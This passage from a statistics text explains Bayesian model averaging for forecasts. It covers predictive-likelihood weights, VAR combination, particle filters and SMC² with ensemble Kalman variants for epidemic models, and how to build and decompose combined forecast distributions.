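The table shows that the odds differ between the three priors almost entirely because of the first observation, which the flexible model had to forecast from its prior alone. The remaining 24 observations shift the odds towards the flexible model by a factor of 5.3 when $\tau = 1$ and 4.0 for both wider priors.

So the forecaster can leave the early forecasts out of the score. The first $m$ observations update the parameters of each model in the usual way, but the model weights stay at their prior values. After that, the weights start to update. The quantity that drives them is the predictive likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the later observations after learning from the first $m$:

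$$p(y_{m+1}, \dots, y_T \mid y_1, \dots, y_m, M) = \frac{p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid M)}{p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid M)}.$$

When a model's weight is based on the marginal likelihood of all the observations divided by that of the training observations, a wide prior lowers both by nearly the same factor, and the arbitrary constant of an improper prior cancels completely. If the first 5 of the 25 observations are used for training, and the first 5 and the last 20 both average 0.5, the flexible model's weight is 0.852 when the prior standard deviation $\tau$ is 1, and 0.845 when it is 10 or 100.

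Eklund and Karlsson (2007), in *Forecast Combination and Model Averaging Using Predictive Measures*, proposed these weights for combining forecasts. Eklund (2006), in *Essays on Forecasting and Bayesian Model Averaging*, presents the same joint work with the full simulation results. Eklund and Karlsson justify the weights by arguing that the marginal likelihood measures forecasting ability only if the prior contains real information. With thousands of candidate regressions, nobody can think through a prior for each, so researchers use a vague default. The marginal likelihood then depends on little more than a penalty for each variable and how closely the regression fits the data used to estimate it.

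The default prior sets the penalty for each extra variable. In their simulations, it cuts the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 58 per variable, but the predictive likelihood by a factor of only about 1.8 when 70 per cent of the data is held out for scoring. With the predictive likelihood, most of the protection against overfitting comes from scoring the held-out forecasts. A regression that fits the training data too closely produces forecasts that are too narrow, so its predictive likelihood falls sharply when later errors are larger than it implied. The same happens to a model whose parameters have shifted since the training period.

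#### What the split costs

Training observations no longer help to tell the models apart. If 20 of the 25 observations in the example were used for training, and the average was again the same in both parts, the flexible model's weight would be only about 0.63 under the wider priors.

Eklund and Karlsson compared the marginal and predictive likelihoods on data generated from a regression with five relevant variables, with 15 candidate variables to choose from. With 380 observations, the true model received an average weight of 79 per cent from the marginal likelihood and 50 per cent from the predictive likelihood, even though the predictive likelihood used only 18 observations for training. Its weaker penalty on unnecessary variables probably explains much of this difference. The forecasts were about equally accurate, with a typical error of 2.50 under both methods.

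The predictive likelihood did better when the true model was not available. After Eklund and her co-author removed two of the relevant variables, the predictive likelihood reduced the typical error from 3.41 to 3.34 at the best split. The error fell much more, from 3.65 to 3.17, when a coefficient changed sign at observation 190 of 230.

These results are for well-chosen splits, and a bad split can raise the error. When the true model was available and only 2 of 230 observations were held out, the error was 3.61, compared with 2.49 for the marginal likelihood. Two forecasts are far too few to rank thousands of regressions. Holding out about 70 per cent worked well when the coefficients were stable, and about 40 per cent when one changed late, but a forecaster does not know in advance which situation applies.

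They also forecast Swedish inflation four quarters ahead for 1999 to 2003, choosing from 77 predictors. The typical error was 0.94 percentage points with the predictive likelihood, 1.52 with the marginal likelihood, and 1.03 for a forecast that inflation would not change. With the marginal likelihood, nearly every model included the population shares of two age groups, while with the predictive likelihood the forecasts relied more on current inflation. The difference in error is large, but it comes from 20 overlapping forecasts in one country.

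These tests kept the held-out part at a fixed length as new data arrived. With running weights, it is simpler to fix the training period and let the held-out part grow. Anthony O'Hagan proved in 1995 that the weights still eventually concentrate on the true model under this scheme, if it is in the set.

A health agency in the third week of an outbreak may have too few observations to set any aside for training. It then needs informative priors, such as a prior on the latent period based on earlier outbreaks of similar diseases, and it should check how much the weights change under other reasonable priors.

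### When models forecast several series

A VAR's marginal likelihood covers all the series in the model, but a central bank may only want a GDP forecast. Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian forecast combination for VAR models*, point out that adding or swapping a series can raise or lower the marginal likelihood without changing how well the model forecasts GDP. If one VAR contains GDP and share prices and another contains GDP and unemployment claims, their marginal likelihoods are computed from different sets of series.

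Even when two models forecast the same series, weights based on the joint likelihood can favour the model that is worse at forecasting the variable of interest. Suppose models A and B both forecast GDP growth and an interest rate, and both treat the two variables as independent within each quarter. Model A scores 0.1 log points per quarter better than B on GDP growth and 0.3 worse on the interest rate. After 40 quarters, the odds based on the joint likelihood are about 3,000 to 1 against A, while the odds based on GDP growth alone are about 55 to 1 in its favour.

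Andersson and Karlsson solve this by integrating the other series out of each predictive distribution, which leaves a distribution for GDP alone. The other series still help to produce the forecast, but only the density at the GDP outcome enters the weights. Andersson and Karlsson also use a training sample, and they note that the resulting weights are not, strictly speaking, posterior model probabilities. The lower bound on the log score still holds for GDP from the date when the weights start, because its derivation requires only that each model's weight is multiplied by its density.

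They tested the method on simulated data in which one extra series helped to forecast the target and five others were not in the true model. When they scored one-step forecasts with 70 of 100 observations held out, models containing the useful series received 92 per cent of the weight on average, and no other extra series exceeded 15 per cent. When they scored forecasts eight steps ahead, the useful series received only 28 per cent, because every model's forecast is wide at that horizon, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

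For US GDP, they combined 988 VARs with up to four series each and forecast from 2000 to mid-2007. One quarter ahead, the combination's typical error was 0.41 percentage points of annual growth. Picking the highest-weighted model gave an error 11 per cent larger, and a simple model using only past GDP gave one 23 per cent larger. But the highest-weighted model did better than the combination from four quarters ahead, and the simple model did better from five. With at most 30 forecasts at each horizon, they did not run formal tests.

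### Prior probabilities for the models

With two or three structurally different models, equal prior probabilities are a sensible default, and moderate departures do little harm. Raising the prior probability of one of two models from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies its odds by 2.3. By comparison, changing $\tau$ from 1 to 100 in the earlier example divided the odds by 87.

Equal probabilities are less neutral in a large set. Of the 988 VARs, one contains only GDP, 18 contain two series, 153 contain three and 816 contain four. Equal probabilities thus put 83 per cent of the prior weight on the largest models because there are more of them. Andersson and Karlsson preferred a prior that divides a model's probability by four for each additional series, which lowers that share to 46 per cent. A forecaster with reason to expect some variables to be useful can also give each variable its own prior probability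 of inclusion.

The choice of prior model probabilities had a large effect on which model ranked first in the simulations. With 30 observations held out, the true model ranked first in 87 per cent of the datasets under the prior that favoured small models, and in 20 per cent when all models had equal prior probabilities. The forecasts differed much less. This prior therefore matters less to a forecaster who only wants a good combined forecast than to one who wants to interpret the individual weights.

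### Similar and dissimilar models

Near-duplicate models split the weight that a single model would have received. In the GDP study, the best model had a weight of only 0.126, although the top ten models all used unemployment claims and together held half the total weight. The third and fourth models differed only in whether they added the NASDAQ or the New York Stock Exchange index. Their weights, 0.059 and 0.044, add up to more than the 0.093 held by the second-ranked model, which added consumption.

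Duplicates can also distort the starting weights. Suppose a health agency has one Hawkes model and two SEIR models that differ only in a minor setting. Equal probabilities of one third give the SEIR approach two thirds of the weight before any data arrive. Giving the Hawkes model one half and each SEIR version one quarter would be better. Another option is to merge the two SEIR versions and treat the setting as an unknown parameter. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) gives similar general advice, recommending a single rich model that includes all the uncertain elements where possible.

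Averaging nearly identical models also does little to reduce forecast error. If two unbiased forecasts have errors of equal size and a correlation of 0.9, their simple average reduces the typical error by about 3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the correlation is 0.3. It is therefore usually better to combine an SEIR model with a Hawkes process than with a second SEIR version. However, BMA only provides this benefit while both models have substantial weight, and when their forecasts are very different, one model may soon receive nearly all of it.

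Adding an unusual model carries little risk under BMA. If a third model is added to two others, all with equal prior probabilities, and proves useless, the combined log score falls by at most log(3/2), or 0.41 points, over the whole record.

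## Estimating the marginal likelihood when there is no formula

The updating rule needs each model's incremental marginal likelihood in every period. Some models have a formula for this number, but an SEIR model with unknown parameters does not, because the number is an average over all parameter values and all the ways the hidden epidemic could have unfolded. The forecaster has to estimate this average by simulation, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in the weights.

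### Exact formulas and simple approximations

The easiest models have a conjugate prior, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. Suppose daily counts follow a Poisson distribution whose unknown mean has a gamma prior with shape $a$ and rate $b$. The predictive distribution of the next count is then negative binomial, and after a count of $y$ the forecaster replaces $a$ with $a + y$ and $b$ with $b + 1$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the prior mean is 4 and a first count of 7 has probability 0.052. After that count, $a = 9$ and $b = 1.5$, so the posterior mean is 6. A VAR with constant coefficients and a conjugate prior also has an exact predictive distribution.

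Many models are state-space models, which have a hidden state that changes over time, such as the number of infectious people, and noisy observations that depend on it. If the parameters are fixed, all relationships are linear and all noise is normal, the Kalman filter gives exact answers. Suppose that, before today's observation, the hidden level has mean 100 and variance 225, and that the measurement noise has variance 175. The predictive distribution of the observation is normal with mean 100 and variance 400. An outcome of 120 gets a density of 0.0121, and the estimate of the level moves 225/400 of the way towards it, to about 111. *SMC2* (Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos, 2013) mentions another exact case, in which the hidden state has finitely many possible values.

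In practice the parameters are usually unknown too. If the forecaster can calculate the density of $y_t$ for any given parameter value, it is enough to average that density over $R$ draws $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(R)}$ from the parameters' posterior:

$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M) \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \theta^{(r)}, M).$$

The draws must come from the posterior that uses only data from before $y_t$ arrived. In the weather model with independent days, averaging over the posterior that already includes the second day would raise that day's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.56, because the forecaster would be using the outcome to predict itself. Forecasters usually obtain the draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior in a long series of random steps. MCMC is simple to apply, but the forecaster typically has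 to rerun it at every date.

A much cheaper option is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It approximates the log marginal likelihood by the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, $\hat\theta$, minus a penalty for each of the $k$ parameters:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid M) \approx \log p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid \hat\theta, M) - \frac{k}{2}\log T.$$

Many programs report this quantity multiplied by −2. In the earlier example with 25 observations averaging 0.5, BIC gives the flexible model a weight of 0.82. The exact weight was 0.80 with a prior standard deviation of 1, but 0.04 with a standard deviation of 100. BIC therefore behaves as if it used a particular, moderately informative prior, so its weights can be far off if the forecaster's prior is very different.

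BIC is least reliable early in a record, when the weights depend most on the prior. After one observation its penalty is zero, since log 1 = 0. If that observation is 0.5, BIC gives the flexible model a weight of 0.53, while the exact weight is 0.43 under the prior with standard deviation 1.

Hidden states also make it unclear how many parameters to count. An SEIR model with a drifting transmission rate could be counted as having one parameter, the size of the drift, or 100 parameters, one transmission rate for each day of a 100-day record. The penalty is 2.3 log points in the first case and 230 in the second. The smaller count is justified if the likelihood is averaged over the hidden states, but that averaged likelihood has no formula.

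### The particle filter

A particle filter estimates that likelihood for one fixed set of parameter values. It represents uncertainty about the hidden state by many simulated versions of it, called particles. In an SEIR model, each particle contains a number of people for every compartment and a current transmission rate. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, has four steps for each new observation:

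1. Resample: draw a new set of particles from the current ones, with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight from the previous observation.
2. Propagate: simulate each particle one period forward using the model's own random rules.
3. Weight: calculate the probability of the actual observation given each particle's new state.
4. Average: take the mean of these weights, which is the estimate of the incremental likelihood.

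Suppose there are four particles, which give expected counts of 4, 6, 8 and 12 after the second step. The model has Poisson noise, and the observed count is 7.

| Particle's expected count | Probability of observing 7 | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.138 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.140 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.044 | 0.11 |

The average probability, 0.095, is the estimate for that day. The next day begins by drawing four particles using the shares in the last column, so the middle two will usually have more descendants than the other two.

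The method only requires the forecaster to simulate the model forward and calculate the probability of an observation given the state. The same code can therefore run structurally different models, such as an SEIR model and a Hawkes process with a drifting reproduction number.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

On the first day, every particle is a random draw from the model's distribution for the hidden state. The expected value of the average weight is therefore exactly $p(y_1 \mid \theta)$.

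For the second day, write $a_n$ for particle $n$'s weight on the first day, and $b_n$ for the probability of the second observation starting from that particle's state. Resampling picks particle $n$ with probability $a_n / \sum_j a_j$. Given the first day's particles, the expected average weight on the second day is thus $\sum_n a_n b_n / \sum_n a_n$. Multiplying by the first day's average weight cancels the denominator:

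$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} a_n\right) \times \frac{\sum_{n} a_n b_n}{\sum_{n} a_n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} a_n b_n.$$

The right side is an average of $N$ independent terms, each with expected value $p(y_1, y_2 \mid \theta)$, so the product of the two daily averages is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood of both days. Chopin and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Pierre Del Moral that the product is unbiased for a record of any length. The second day's average is slightly biased because it estimates a ratio, but the bias disappears as the number of particles grows.

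The logarithm of an unbiased likelihood estimate is still too low on average. If the error in the log-likelihood is roughly normal with variance $v$, the average shortfall is about $v/2$. A model with a noisier filter would therefore tend to get a lower estimated log-likelihood, even if it forecast equally well.

The variance of the log estimate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record, so the number of particles has to grow at about the same rate to keep the variance stable.

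### Adding unknown parameters with SMC²

SMC² adds a second layer for the parameters. The forecaster draws many parameter values from the prior and runs a separate particle filter for each. When an observation arrives, each filter runs one step and produces an estimated likelihood, and the forecaster multiplies the weight of that parameter draw by this estimate.

SMC² extends iterated batch importance sampling (IBIS), which Nicolas Chopin introduced in 2002. IBIS reweights parameter draws in the same way but needs the exact likelihood for each draw. In economics, *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) applies SMC² to VARs whose error variances change over time. These variances are hidden, so the exact likelihood that IBIS needs is unavailable.

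After many observations, a few parameter draws usually hold most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone. With weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_R$ on the $R$ draws, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_r \omega_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \omega_r^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $R$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one draw has all the weight. The four weights in the table above give 3.3. A common rule is to act when the effective sample size falls below half the number of draws.

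The forecaster then resamples the parameter draws in proportion to their weights. This leaves many identical copies, which a Metropolis-Hastings move spreads out again. For each draw $\theta$, the forecaster proposes a new value $\theta^*$, often from a normal distribution fitted to the current draws, and runs a new particle filter for it over the whole record. The new value replaces the old one with probability

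$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\theta^*)\,\hat{L}_t(\theta^*)\,q(\theta \mid \theta^*)}{p(\theta)\,\hat{L}_t(\theta)\,q(\theta^* \mid \theta)}\right\},$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior density, $\hat{L}_t$ is the filter's estimate of the likelihood of all observations up to $t$, and $q$ is the density of the proposal. If the prior and proposal terms cancel, a value with 40 per cent of the current likelihood has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance.

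The likelihoods in this ratio are estimates, but the moves still target the correct posterior for the parameters with any fixed number of state particles. Chopin and colleagues prove this using the fact that the likelihood estimate is unbiased. Too few particles make the method inefficient, however, because a draw whose likelihood was overestimated by chance is hard to replace, which lowers the acceptance rate.

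The incremental marginal likelihood is the weighted average of the filters' estimates, using the weights from before the new observation:

$$\hat{p}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M) = \frac{\sum_r \omega_{t-1,r}\; \hat{p}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \theta^{(r)}, M)}{\sum_r \omega_{t-1,r}}.$$

The weather model used the same kind of average, with exact likelihoods. Multiplying these averages over time gives the estimated marginal likelihood, which takes almost no extra computing because the filters have already produced every term.

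In plain pseudocode, the algorithm for one model is:

```
Draw R parameter values from the prior. Give each a weight of 1
and its own particle filter.
Set log_evidence to 0.

For each new observation:
    For each parameter draw r:
        Run one step of its particle filter.
        Set lik[r] to the average of the particle weights.

    increment = sum of weight[r] * lik[r], divided by sum of weight[r]
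    log_evidence = log_evidence + log(increment)

    For each parameter draw r:
        weight[r] = weight[r] * lik[r]

    If the effective sample size is below R / 2:
        Resample the draws, with their filters, in proportion to weight.
        Reset every weight to 1.
        For each draw:
            Propose a new parameter value.
            Run a new particle filter from the first observation to now.
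            Accept or reject the new value by Metropolis-Hastings.
```

To average several models, the forecaster runs this separately for each model and uses the increments in the recursion for the model weights, as Temfack and Wyse do for their two epidemic models. The runs can be done on different computers.

### The cost of rerunning the filters

Most of the computing time goes into the moves. With 1,000 parameter draws and 200 state particles per draw, an ordinary update takes 200,000 simulated steps. Moving every draw once on day 100 takes 20 million steps, because each new filter has to start from the first day. Some forecasters move each draw five times, which takes 100 million steps, the same number as 500 ordinary updates.

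Moves become less frequent as the record grows, because each new observation changes the posterior less, but the number of state particles has to increase. Under simplifying assumptions, Chopin and colleagues show that total computation grows with the square of the number of observations, so doubling the record takes about four times as much computation. For IBIS, the growth is linear. Memory is less of a problem, because the forecaster can discard old particle states and keep only the latest ones and each draw's total likelihood.

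The number of state particles can adjust automatically. Chopin and colleagues suggest doubling it when the acceptance rate of the moves falls below a chosen level. Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025), in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, instead run the filter several times at a central parameter value. If the variance of the log-likelihood estimates exceeds 1.5, they multiply the number of particles by that variance.

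A variance of 1.5 is large for a single filter, but the evidence averages over many filters. If equally weighted draws had independent errors of this size, the log of their average would have a standard error of about 0.06 with 1,000 draws and about 0.26 with 50. The real error is often larger, because copied draws share past errors and the draws are a random sample from the posterior.

### What happens after an abrupt change

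Simulation is least accurate when an observation is far from the model's forecast. If the observation noise is small and a count lies three standard deviations above a normal forecast, only about one particle in 740 will reach it. A filter with 200 particles will usually have none that far out, so the few nearest ones determine the estimate. The bootstrap filter is especially prone to this problem because it simulates particles forward without using the next observation.

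The same can happen among the parameter draws. After a jump in cases, nearly all the weight may move to a few draws that allow large changes in transmission. The resample-and-move step restores variety among the draws, but it cannot correct an increment that the forecaster has already estimated poorly. Days with such jumps also tend to shift the model weights most, as period 3 did in the five-period example.

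Chopin and colleagues tested SMC² on 1,000 simulated daily asset returns with a large jump in volatility on day 407. In all five runs, the algorithm increased the number of state particles around then. They compared it with a simpler method that treats the parameters as part of the hidden state and never moves them. Even with 100,000 particles, the simpler method had only one surviving particle by about day 700.

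Another alternative, the Liu and West filter, adds small random changes to the parameters instead of making Metropolis-Hastings moves. With about as much computing time as SMC², it estimated the log evidence with a systematic error, including a large break at the jump. Chopin and colleagues attribute the break to predictive distributions whose tails were too thin. A forecaster using these estimates could have mistaken a fault in the simulation for evidence against the model.

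They also compared three volatility models on 753 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2007. The models' relative evidence changed after a large jump in volatility around day 550, but the differences stayed within a few log points. Weights based on such small differences would be reliable only if simulation error were well below one log point.

### How simulation error changes the weights

Suppose two models have equal posterior probabilities, but simulation error raises model A's estimated log evidence by 1 relative to model B's. The estimated odds are then $e^1$, or 2.72 to 1, instead of even. Model A gets a weight of 2.72/3.72 = 0.73 and model B gets 0.27.

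An error of $\delta$ in the difference between two log evidences multiplies the odds by $e^\delta$. The table shows the weight model A receives.

| Correct weight of A | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The weights depend only on the absolute differences in log evidence between the models, so an error of 1 can matter even when the total is in the hundreds. An error on one day also affects the weights on later days, because the recursion multiplies all later increments by it.

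If each model's log evidence is estimated in a separate run with a standard error of 0.3, the difference between two models' estimates has a standard error of 0.42. When the two models should have equal weight, an error of that size gives one a weight of 0.60 and the other 0.40. This does little harm if the models make similar forecasts, but it matters if one predicts a rising epidemic and the other a falling one.

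The simplest check is to run each model several times with different random numbers and recompute the weights. If the weights vary too much, the forecaster can use more parameter draws or state particles, or combine the runs by averaging their estimated marginal likelihoods. Averaging the logarithms instead would keep the downward bias. The earlier precaution against rounding to zero applies here too.

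Repeated runs reveal only random error. If the method is approximate, as most of the faster versions of SMC² are, the runs can agree closely and still all be wrong.

### Faster versions of SMC²

Some changes save time without altering what the algorithm estimates. *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) describes a version that spreads the parameter draws over many processors. With enough processors, running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. *Hess-MC2* (2025) uses the slope and curvature of the likelihood to propose better parameter values, because random steps can explore the possible values slowly when there are many parameters.

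Golightly and colleagues reduce the number of filters that must restart from the first observation. They use the three nearest existing draws to make a quick estimate of a proposed value's likelihood, and run a filter only if the proposal passes an acceptance step based on that estimate. A second acceptance step corrects for errors in the estimate. This cut computing time by about 10 to 30 per cent in three of their applications.

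#### Using only a recent window

Another way to save time is to rerun the filters over only a window of recent observations. Temfack and Wyse (2025) call this online SMC² in *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models*. The computing time per move then stops growing once the record is longer than the window.

They tested it on two simulated epidemics of 100 days. With a 20-day window, it was 1.7 times as fast as standard SMC² in the first and 3.2 times as fast in the second, where abrupt changes in transmission triggered more late moves. With an 80-day window, the gains were only 2 and 6 per cent. Processing 365 days of Irish COVID-19 data with an 80-day window took less than five hours.

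The parameter estimates were generally close to those from the full record. In the first epidemic, the estimated daily rate of leaving the exposed group was 0.39 with the 20-day window (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.65) and 0.36 with standard SMC² (0.24 to 0.55). The true value was 0.33.

The window affects the marginal likelihood estimate as well as the parameters. A move can accept a value that fits the last 20 days but that older data had nearly ruled out. The parameter draws then no longer represent the posterior given the whole record, and the next increment is an average over the wrong distribution. This may be harmless when transmission is the main thing that changes, but the resulting error may differ between two structurally different models.

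#### Replacing the particle filter

The largest gains come from replacing the inner particle filter with an ensemble Kalman filter, which also simulates many versions of the hidden state forward. It then treats their distribution as normal and shifts each version towards the new observation with the same kind of update as the ordinary Kalman filter. No version loses its weight, so the method needs far fewer versions than a particle filter. The incremental likelihood is the normal density at the observation.

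Two groups developed this idea independently in 2025. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) adapts it to case counts by letting the noise variance rise with the expected count. Golightly and colleagues tested a similar algorithm on a predator-prey model and on Lorenz 96, a standard test system with an adjustable number of variables.

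| Test | Standard SMC² | Ensemble version | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated epidemic 1 | 2,277 seconds | 467 seconds | 4.9 |
| Simulated epidemic 2 | 3,929 seconds | 639 seconds | 6.1 |
| Simulated epidemic 3 | 3,766 seconds | 543 seconds | 6.9 |
| Predator-prey model | 561 seconds | 129 seconds | 4.3 |
| Lorenz 96, 10 variables | 2,737 minutes | 147 minutes | 19 |

The Lorenz 96 result comes from a single run of each method, but a large gain is plausible because the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the number of observed variables in a particle filter, but only roughly linearly in an ensemble filter. Standard SMC² needed 4,762 state particles in that test, and the ensemble version needed 249.

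In the epidemic tests, the two methods estimated the reproduction number about equally well. The average errors were 0.30 for standard SMC² and 0.31 for the ensemble version in the first epidemic, 0.27 and 0.23 in the second, and 0.31 and 0.28 in the third. In the predator-prey model, the ensemble version's estimates of two parameters were about 1 and 2 per cent too low on average, while those from standard SMC² were within about 0.3 per cent of the true values. An intermediate method that corrects part of the normal approximation took 287 seconds and roughly halved the ensemble version's larger error.

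These comparisons concern hidden states and parameters. The evidence is more sensitive because it depends on the density at every outcome, including those in the tails. Suppose all of a model's ensemble members expect 100 cases, with negative binomial noise that has a standard deviation of 33. If 100 cases occur, the exact probability is 0.0119 and the normal approximation gives 0.0120. If 200 occur, the exact probability is 0.00036 and the approximation gives 0.00013. Using the approximation on that one day lowers the model's log evidence by 1.03, enough to change equal weights on two models to 0.26 and 0.74.

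The approximation would distort the weights most if the forecaster used it for only one of the models. A Hawkes process with exact negative binomial probabilities could then gain weight over an SEIR model only because the approximation made the SEIR model's tails too thin. Using the ensemble filter for both would reduce this problem but not remove it, since the two models may predict different counts for the same day.

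For two models of daily counts, standard SMC² is often fast enough. On US mpox data from May to December 2022, Temfack and Wyse needed nearly 2.5 hours for a standard run over all 240 days and 16 minutes for the ensemble version. A health agency that updates its forecasts once a day could run the standard method overnight and use the ensemble version to try out priors and model designs. When larger models make the standard method too slow, the agency could still compare the two methods on a short stretch of data that includes an abrupt change.

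## Building the combined forecast and measuring its uncertainty

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' predictive distributions. For most models the forecaster has simulated draws instead of a formula, and can build the combination by simulation too. Each draw takes three steps:

1. Choose a model at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Choose a parameter value from that model's posterior.
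3. Simulate an outcome from the model with that parameter value, including the noise.

After 10,000 draws, the share of outcomes above 150 estimates the combined probability of more than 150 cases. The 250th lowest and 250th highest outcomes are the ends of a 95 per cent interval. If the model has a hidden state, the forecaster also draws the current state before simulating the outcome.

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that forecasters who already store draws from each model can pool them. Pooling equal numbers gives every model the same weight, so under BMA the forecaster has to take draws in proportion to the model weights, for example 7,000 from one model and 3,000 from the other. Temfack and Wyse save computing time by keeping only 100 parameter draws per model, chosen according to the draws' own weights.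 In their tests on simulated epidemics, each parameter draw came with 200 simulated states, which gave 20,000 values per model.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging interval ends

Suppose two models give normal forecasts of next week's cases. The first has weight 0.7, mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The second has weight 0.3, mean 130 and standard deviation 15. The combined mean is the weighted average of the two point forecasts, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 130 = 109, so a forecaster who only needs the mean can skip the simulation.

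The interval of the combined distribution differs from the weighted average of the models' intervals. The models' 95 per cent intervals are 80 to 120 and 101 to 159, and averaging their ends with the same weights gives 86 to 132. The 95 per cent interval of the combined distribution is 82 to 151. Under the combined distribution, the probability of an outcome outside the averaged interval is about 20 per cent, and most of that probability lies above it.

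Quantile averaging averages the models' values at every probability level, not only at the two ends of an interval. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares it with mixing probabilities for two equally weighted normal forecasts, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. The quantile average is a single normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. The mixture has the same mean but two peaks, near 100 and 120, with a low point near 108 between them. If a hospital can handle 125 cases, the probability of exceeding that number is about 8 per cent under the mixture and 2 per cent under the quantile average.

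The two methods suit different beliefs about why the models disagree. As Howerton and colleagues explain, quantile averaging treats each forecast as a noisy estimate of one true distribution, so it makes sense for high and low forecasts to cancel. Mixing treats the forecasts as alternative accounts of what could happen. BMA assumes that one of the listed models is right, so mixing suits it better. If cases will be near either 100 or 120, quantile averaging can produce a misleading forecast centred on 110.

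The combined distribution has two peaks only when the forecasts are far apart relative to their widths. For two normal distributions with equal weights and the same standard deviation, the means must differ by more than two standard deviations. The example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has one peak near 100 and a long shoulder on the right, because the second forecast is wide and has less weight. If its standard deviation were 10 instead of 15, a small second peak would appear near 129. A forecaster should plot the distribution before reporting it, since a mean and an interval would not show either shape.

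### Three sources of variance

The variance of the combined forecast splits into outcome noise, parameter uncertainty and disagreement between models. For a given parameter value $\theta$ in model $k$, let $\mu_k(\theta)$ be the mean of the outcome and $v_k(\theta)$ its variance. Averaging over the parameter's posterior gives three numbers for each model:

- $N_k$, the average of $v_k(\theta)$, which is the noise that would remain if the parameters were known;
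- $P_k$, the variance of $\mu_k(\theta)$, which comes from not knowing the parameters;
- $m_k$, the average of $\mu_k(\theta)$, which is the model's mean forecast.

The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus its squared mean. For a given parameter value, the average of $y^2$ is therefore $v_k(\theta) + \mu_k(\theta)^2$. Averaging this over the posterior gives $N_k + P_k + m_k^2$. The mixture averages again over models, with weights $w_k$, and its variance is what remains after subtracting the square of the combined mean $m = \sum_k w_k m_k$:

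$$\text{Var}(y) = \sum_k w_k N_k + \sum_k w_k P_k + \sum_k w_k m_k^2 - m^2.$$

The last two terms are equal to the weighted average squared distance of the models' means from the combined mean, so

$$\text{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k N_k}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k P_k}_{\text{parameters}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (m_k - m)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

In the example, suppose the first model's variance of 100 is made up of 64 from noise and 36 from uncertainty about its parameters, and the second model's variance of 225 is made up of 100 from noise and 125 from parameter uncertainty. The variance from disagreement between the models is 0.7 × (100 − 109)² + 0.3 × (130 − 109)² = 56.7 + 132.3 = 189.

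| Source | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome noise | 64 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Parameter uncertainty | 36 | 125 | 62.7 |
| Disagreement between models | 0 | 0 | 189.0 |
| Total variance | 100 | 225 | 326.5 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 15 | 18.1 |

More than half of the combined variance comes from the difference between the two models' forecasts, and the combined forecast is wider than either model's own. The first model alone gives a 2 per cent chance of more than 120 cases, compared with 24 per cent for the combination.

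With two models, the disagreement part of the variance equals $w(1-w)$ times the squared difference between their means, so it is largest when the weights are equal and approaches zero as either weight approaches one. If the first model's weight rose to 0.99, disagreement would add only 8.9 to the variance and the combined standard deviation would be 10.5, even though the models' forecasts were still 30 cases apart. A narrow BMA forecast can therefore mean that the models agree or that one of them has nearly all the weight. Reporting the individual forecasts next to the combined one lets readers tell which.

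Simulation gives all three parts. For each parameter draw, the forecaster calculates the mean and variance of the outcome. The average of the variances is the noise part, and the variance of the means is the parameter part. If the means also come from simulation, each needs many simulated outcomes. With 10 per parameter draw, the first model's noise would add 64/10 = 6.4 to the estimate of its parameter variance, whose true value is 36.

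In an epidemic model, the noise part under this definition includes uncertainty about the hidden state, such as how many people are infectious today. Amisano and Geweke use a similar division in *Analysis of variance for bayesian inference* and note that further splits are possible. Separating out hidden-state uncertainty would help an agency decide whether to pay for a survey of current infections, because a survey could reduce that part of the variance.

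### What best-fit parameters leave out

Some forecasters skip the second step of the simulation and always use the best-fitting parameter values. This removes the parameter part of the variance and the uncertainty about the size of the noise. In their study of US macroeconomic models, Amisano and Geweke measured how much this hurts forecasts by comparing each quarter's full predictive distribution with one that used only the most probable parameter values, estimated from the same earlier data.

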